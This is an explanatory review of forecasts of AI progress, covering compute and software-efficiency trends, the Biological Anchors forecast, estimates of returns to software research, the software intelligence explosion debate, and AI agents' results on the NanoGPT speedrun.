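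MacAskill and Moorhouse use more than one of these assumptions. In their moderate scenario, training compute grows 2.5× a year for a decade, and they slow software progress in proportion, from 3× to 2×. In another scenario, training compute doesn't grow, but software efficiency improves 2.5× a year. That scenario begins after AI systems have matched human researchers, so the supply of research effort is much larger.

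### Task lengths under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast in which all software progress depends on compute, because researchers need compute for their experiments. They model progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is software efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better, and λ reflects how much extra compute speeds up research. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

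They combine this with their equation for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Assuming that experiments and training runs each take a constant share of a developer's compute, they get

growth in horizon = slope × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

with all growth measured in logarithms. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

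One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. If the past trend continued, models would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. The delay is seven years for 80% reliability on month-long tasks, but only two for 50% reliability on week-long tasks. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

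Whitfill and colleagues call their main assumption contestable, and the historical record is not enough to test it. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. We would see the same two trends if software had improved just as steadily for reasons unrelated to compute.

Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if researchers' labor also matters. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the slight leveling off among the largest Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models had a much larger effect, increasing the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

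*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend, but that developers will make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, hiring more researchers would not help, because compute is the only input to research.

### How much compute new methods need

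*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers need to find better methods. It examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs.

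Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation. Many of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that they work. These innovations may still need many chips, though. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across GPUs, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

For the other innovations, compute use grew about 2.5× a year, with an interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. Even so, researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many FLOP.

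These figures leave out failed experiments, work inside closed companies and much of the later testing on larger models. That testing can be essential. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But some innovations may have needed less compute than their inventors used, because researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

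Barnett's findings are compatible with the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. Under their equation, if experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. An invention developed with little compute may also need large training runs before it produces large gains. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine, but most of its estimated gain over the LSTM comes from far larger runs.

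### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published *Biological Anchors*, the most influential forecast based on effective compute. Cotra estimated how much compute developers would need to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person, with 2020 methods. Cotra based the estimates on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, then projected when developers could afford that much compute, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. The central forecast was the 2050s, which many forecasters now consider too late.

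Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to the software term. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and from a halving time of about 13 months for integer programming. Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than most of these figures, about 30% a year, because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear test, while nobody had yet trained an AGI and doing so might require progress on several separate problems. She warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

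| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Software efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Astral Codex Ten gives all of these figures except the 2.8×, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 77% of the gap between expected and observed growth in effective compute. Nearly a third of the software error came from lowering Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68× a year to 1.3×. The rest arose because later estimates of the rate for language models were higher than theirs for image recognition. Their own high estimate for translation was an early hint of this.

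Such errors compound because these forecasts span many orders of magnitude. At constant rates, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6× a year and 12 years at 10.7×. Correcting only the software term gives 13 years.

The corrected forecast still isn't reliable, because the biological estimates of how much compute AGI needs are untested. The "observed" 3.0× is also very uncertain, since it comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and has a very wide interval. If part of the 3.0× depended on larger training runs, forecasters also can't project it separately from compute.

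### Software progress in later models

Cotra treated software progress as a trend over time, but later forecasters calculate it from the resources that go into research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE do this. Both models estimate how many research tasks AI can perform, and combine this with the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers. They then convert the total research input into software efficiency, using an equation that allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.

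Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in about 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also calculates software progress from research inputs. But it estimates how much effective compute AGI requires by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, not by comparison with the brain. It expects that trend to bend downward if growth in compute or staff slows, and upward as AI takes over more of the research. In most of its simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress toward AGI. The model has no separate term for data, and implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

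In all these models, less compute for experiments means slower software progress. But according to Epoch AI's review, existing models of AI-driven research don't count larger training runs as a source of software gains. If the scale-dependent gains are real, such models underestimate how much a slowdown in training compute would reduce software gains.

### Could software make up for slower compute growth?

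Recent experience gives some support to the idea that software could keep AI improving. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, whereas each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. It attributes the pause in scaling to a shortage of GPUs and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025.

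AI abilities still kept rising. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored above the faster trend.

Total compute kept growing during this period, even though the largest known training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Developers could therefore run more experiments, and reasoning models used more compute for each answer. The results don't show how fast software would improve if compute for experiments and inference stopped growing too.

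The evidence that software gains would fade if computing power grew more slowly comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who extrapolate from very small models and attribute most of the past gain to changes whose benefits depend on scale. Whitfill and colleagues also forecast slower software progress, but because they assume that researchers with less compute make fewer discoveries. If both are right, a slowdown would reduce both the gains from existing methods and the supply of new ones.

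In the 2026 experiment that swapped training recipes and datasets, efficiency at a fixed 10^19 FLOP rose 1.57× a year, which gives a rough idea of how fast software can improve without larger training runs. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept rising at that rate, effective compute would grow about tenfold in five years. By Epoch AI's central figures, which also count post-training, effective compute now grows 50-fold in one year.

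## Forecasts when AI improves software on fixed hardware

Once AI systems can do AI research, better software could let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could then improve the software further. If this loop keeps speeding up without any new chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that some experts expect such a loop to compress several years of AI progress into one. Others think an obstacle will prevent this, such as the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms or a shortage of compute.

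### When the loop speeds up

Each improvement makes research faster but also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Forecasters summarize the balance with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the pace of research is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new work as the one before (1 unit, then 2, then 4). But the previous doubling has also made the software 2^r times as efficient, so the chips do the work 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months:

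| Doubling of cumulative research | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 64× | 8× | 2.8× |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though software keeps improving in both cases. With r = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 24 months, so a real explosion would have to hit some limit that the formula leaves out.

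### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has yet watched AI run this loop alone, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research. If research input grows at a steady rate, cumulative input eventually grows at the same rate, and the formula gives

r = (growth in software efficiency) / (growth in research input)

with both growth rates measured in logarithms. Past software progress is the numerator, so all the uncertainty about its rate carries over into r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. With that as the denominator, software progress of 2.8-fold a year gives an r of 1.2, and 10-fold gives 2.7. Epoch AI's interval of 2- to 50-fold gives anything from 0.8 to 4.5.

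Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists their range alongside estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and Ho and Whitfill:

| Field | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | None | 1–4 |
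| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges for vision and chess include 1, so they can't settle the question. The estimate for language models is higher, but it depends on the statistical studies that Whitfill himself has criticized.

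In Epoch AI's review, Ho argues that some estimates of r are too low because they assume software progress of 3-fold a year, a problem Eth and Davidson also pointed out. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, and he expects the correction to raise r several-fold, but the formula gives an increase of only about twofold (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). He cautions that software progress may have sped up only recently, in which case the higher rate doesn't apply to the whole period.

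### Gains measured while compute grew

Training compute grew throughout the years over which past software progress was measured, but it would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion. Methods such as the Transformer save more compute in larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from the growth in run size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP, and the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1. By the time the largest runs use 10^25 FLOP, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4. An analyst who counts the 4-fold gain will overestimate how much compute the same discovery would save on fixed hardware.

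How far r should fall is disputed. In its notes on scale dependence, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which would roughly halve r. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Davidson also considered the possibility that progress would be half as fast with fixed training compute, and wrote that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion.

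By late November, Davidson had concluded that the effect was probably small. He describes how he thinks AI companies measure their progress, again with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of 3.3-fold. To find the gain on fixed chips, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it.

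| | New model at full size | New methods at last year's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

Since r is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, it falls by about a quarter (ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 = 0.76). An r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, which rules out an explosion, but any r above about 1.3 would stay above 1.

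The fall is smaller than in Forethought's notes because the reference algorithm is newer. When the LSTM is the reference, every later increase in the Transformer's advantage counts as new progress. A company that compares its methods with the previous year's counts only the increase due to one year's growth in compute.

This reply is weak because the size of its correction depends on invented numbers and Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. If the new methods gained as much from scale as the Transformer did over the LSTM, tripling the compute would raise their advantage about 1.5-fold instead of 1.3-fold, and r would fall by about a third. The published estimates of r may need a larger correction because they rely on studies that cover about a decade and mostly ignore scale dependence.

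Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle this. His second calculation requires the scaling curve for last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's scale. To calculate r from the gain, outsiders would also need to know how fast the company's research staff and experimental compute had grown. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for publishing such data.

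Ho gives more weight to scale dependence, which he says in Epoch AI's review makes existing estimates of r too high. He now considers an explosion less likely than he used to. AI researchers might still find methods that help a great deal without larger training runs, or improve the training data enough to keep progress going. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Even so, he sees a roughly 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year.

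Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in compute may make a new set of methods worthwhile. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, AI might find many improvements that don't work at 10^27. If so, past progress is a poor guide to how many improvements remain at larger scales.

### Experiments also need compute

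Even millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. The strength of the objection depends on how well research labor can substitute for compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without extra compute. Above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

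Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated this elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. According to Tadepalli, the estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

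The estimates differ because the largest models keep growing. If a company has ten times as much compute but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it can't run any more full-scale experiments than before. Its compute has grown tenfold by the first measure but not at all by the second.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI then supplies 100 times as much labor on the same chips. Research output rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero. Which value is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

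Evidence from past inventions is mixed. Josephson and his colleagues found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and concluded that an explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem. But Barnett estimates that eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied, before any testing on larger models. Ho suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute, which would test the objection more directly than either study.

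### Running out of human examples

Much past software progress came from better data, which developers often get by paying experts to demonstrate tasks or by turning existing software into exercises. Once AI surpasses the best people, these methods stop providing better data. In Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, Davidson accepts that AI would then have to create its own training data, which is harder. AI would also lose the benefit of human writing about current methods as it replaced those methods with its own. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of explanations and examples, but no similar material would exist for a newly invented method.

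Davidson argues that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same factor. If each step in the r = 2 example took 50% longer, the three doublings would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months instead of 12, 6 and 3. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time an explosion took. The argument fails if good data become harder to create at every step, since that would lower r.

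### More researchers and more capable researchers

Most models of an explosion treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks.

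In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks very quickly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to be split among them.

The returns to efficiency are the familiar r, measured mainly by how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithms and research staff by 0.86, so

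efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The returns to capability are

capability returns = (k × s × growth in horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth in staff)

Here k = 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rare, s = 0.46 is software's share of the growth in the horizon, and σ = 0.61 measures how easily progress on one research task substitutes for progress on another. The logarithm of the horizon grows by 1.93 a year, which gives capability returns of about 3.5.

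Both returns exceed 1, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

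The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Each would give a different result if it were the only one:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models | 3.2× | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training of language models | 2.7× | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 2.5× | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Only the gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 1/6 | 0.10 |

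The estimate from prices gets the most weight because an explosion depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. But it covers only a few models over 19 months. If better memory accounts for enough of the fall in prices that software improved only 2-fold a year, the estimated returns drop to 0.8.

The capability figure is also based on little evidence. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind the main estimate of k took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its research work. These ratings would be a more direct measure, but Anthropic has published only totals.

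Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to assess the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined. In the model, people always keep some share of the research, so it is also unsuitable for studying full automation. AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion.

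### Signs of acceleration

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but not a runaway explosion soon.

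If the strength of the loop means the same thing as r, Naam estimates r at between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the published estimates. Among Tadepalli's inputs, only the gains that don't depend on scale give a figure that low. The need for exponentially more resources doesn't by itself show that r is below 1, because research input would also grow exponentially, or faster, if AI progress supplied it. Whether r exceeds 1 depends on how much software improves for each doubling of that input. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

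Writing in September, Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Two months later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's chart of its base models' losses on code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The chart doesn't separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs.

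METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion.

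This is the most direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. Adding a large amount of AI labor speeds up progress even if r is low. An explosion requires the resulting improvements to keep speeding up progress without the growth in computing power that Anthropic has had.

### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Contests with a fixed goal show more clearly what AI models can do in research without human help. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun about optimizers. The starting score was 3,290 and the best human score was 2,600, with lower scores being better.

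| Model | Score after 24 hours | Best score | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 days |

No model matched the human record. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap on the first day and needed more than a week to close another 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 (963 versus 811) but did worse.

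The contest measures how well agents improve the training of a small model when they can test each idea quickly and score it automatically. It doesn't test whether the improvements work in large models, where one experiment may occupy thousands of chips. The improvements are also modest in absolute terms, because the human record is 21% below the starting score and Fable 5's result is 17% below.

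Fable 5's slowing progress fits a pattern that METR described in July 2026. On research tasks, agents did better than people when both had small budgets but worse when both had large ones. METR proposes tracking the budget at which the two perform equally well, which it calls the expenditure horizon. If agents outperform people at every budget across AI research, this break-even point will no longer exist, and AI will have automated the research by many companies' definitions. METR suggests analysts could then measure the returns to agents' work directly, for example as the cost of each 1% gain in efficiency.
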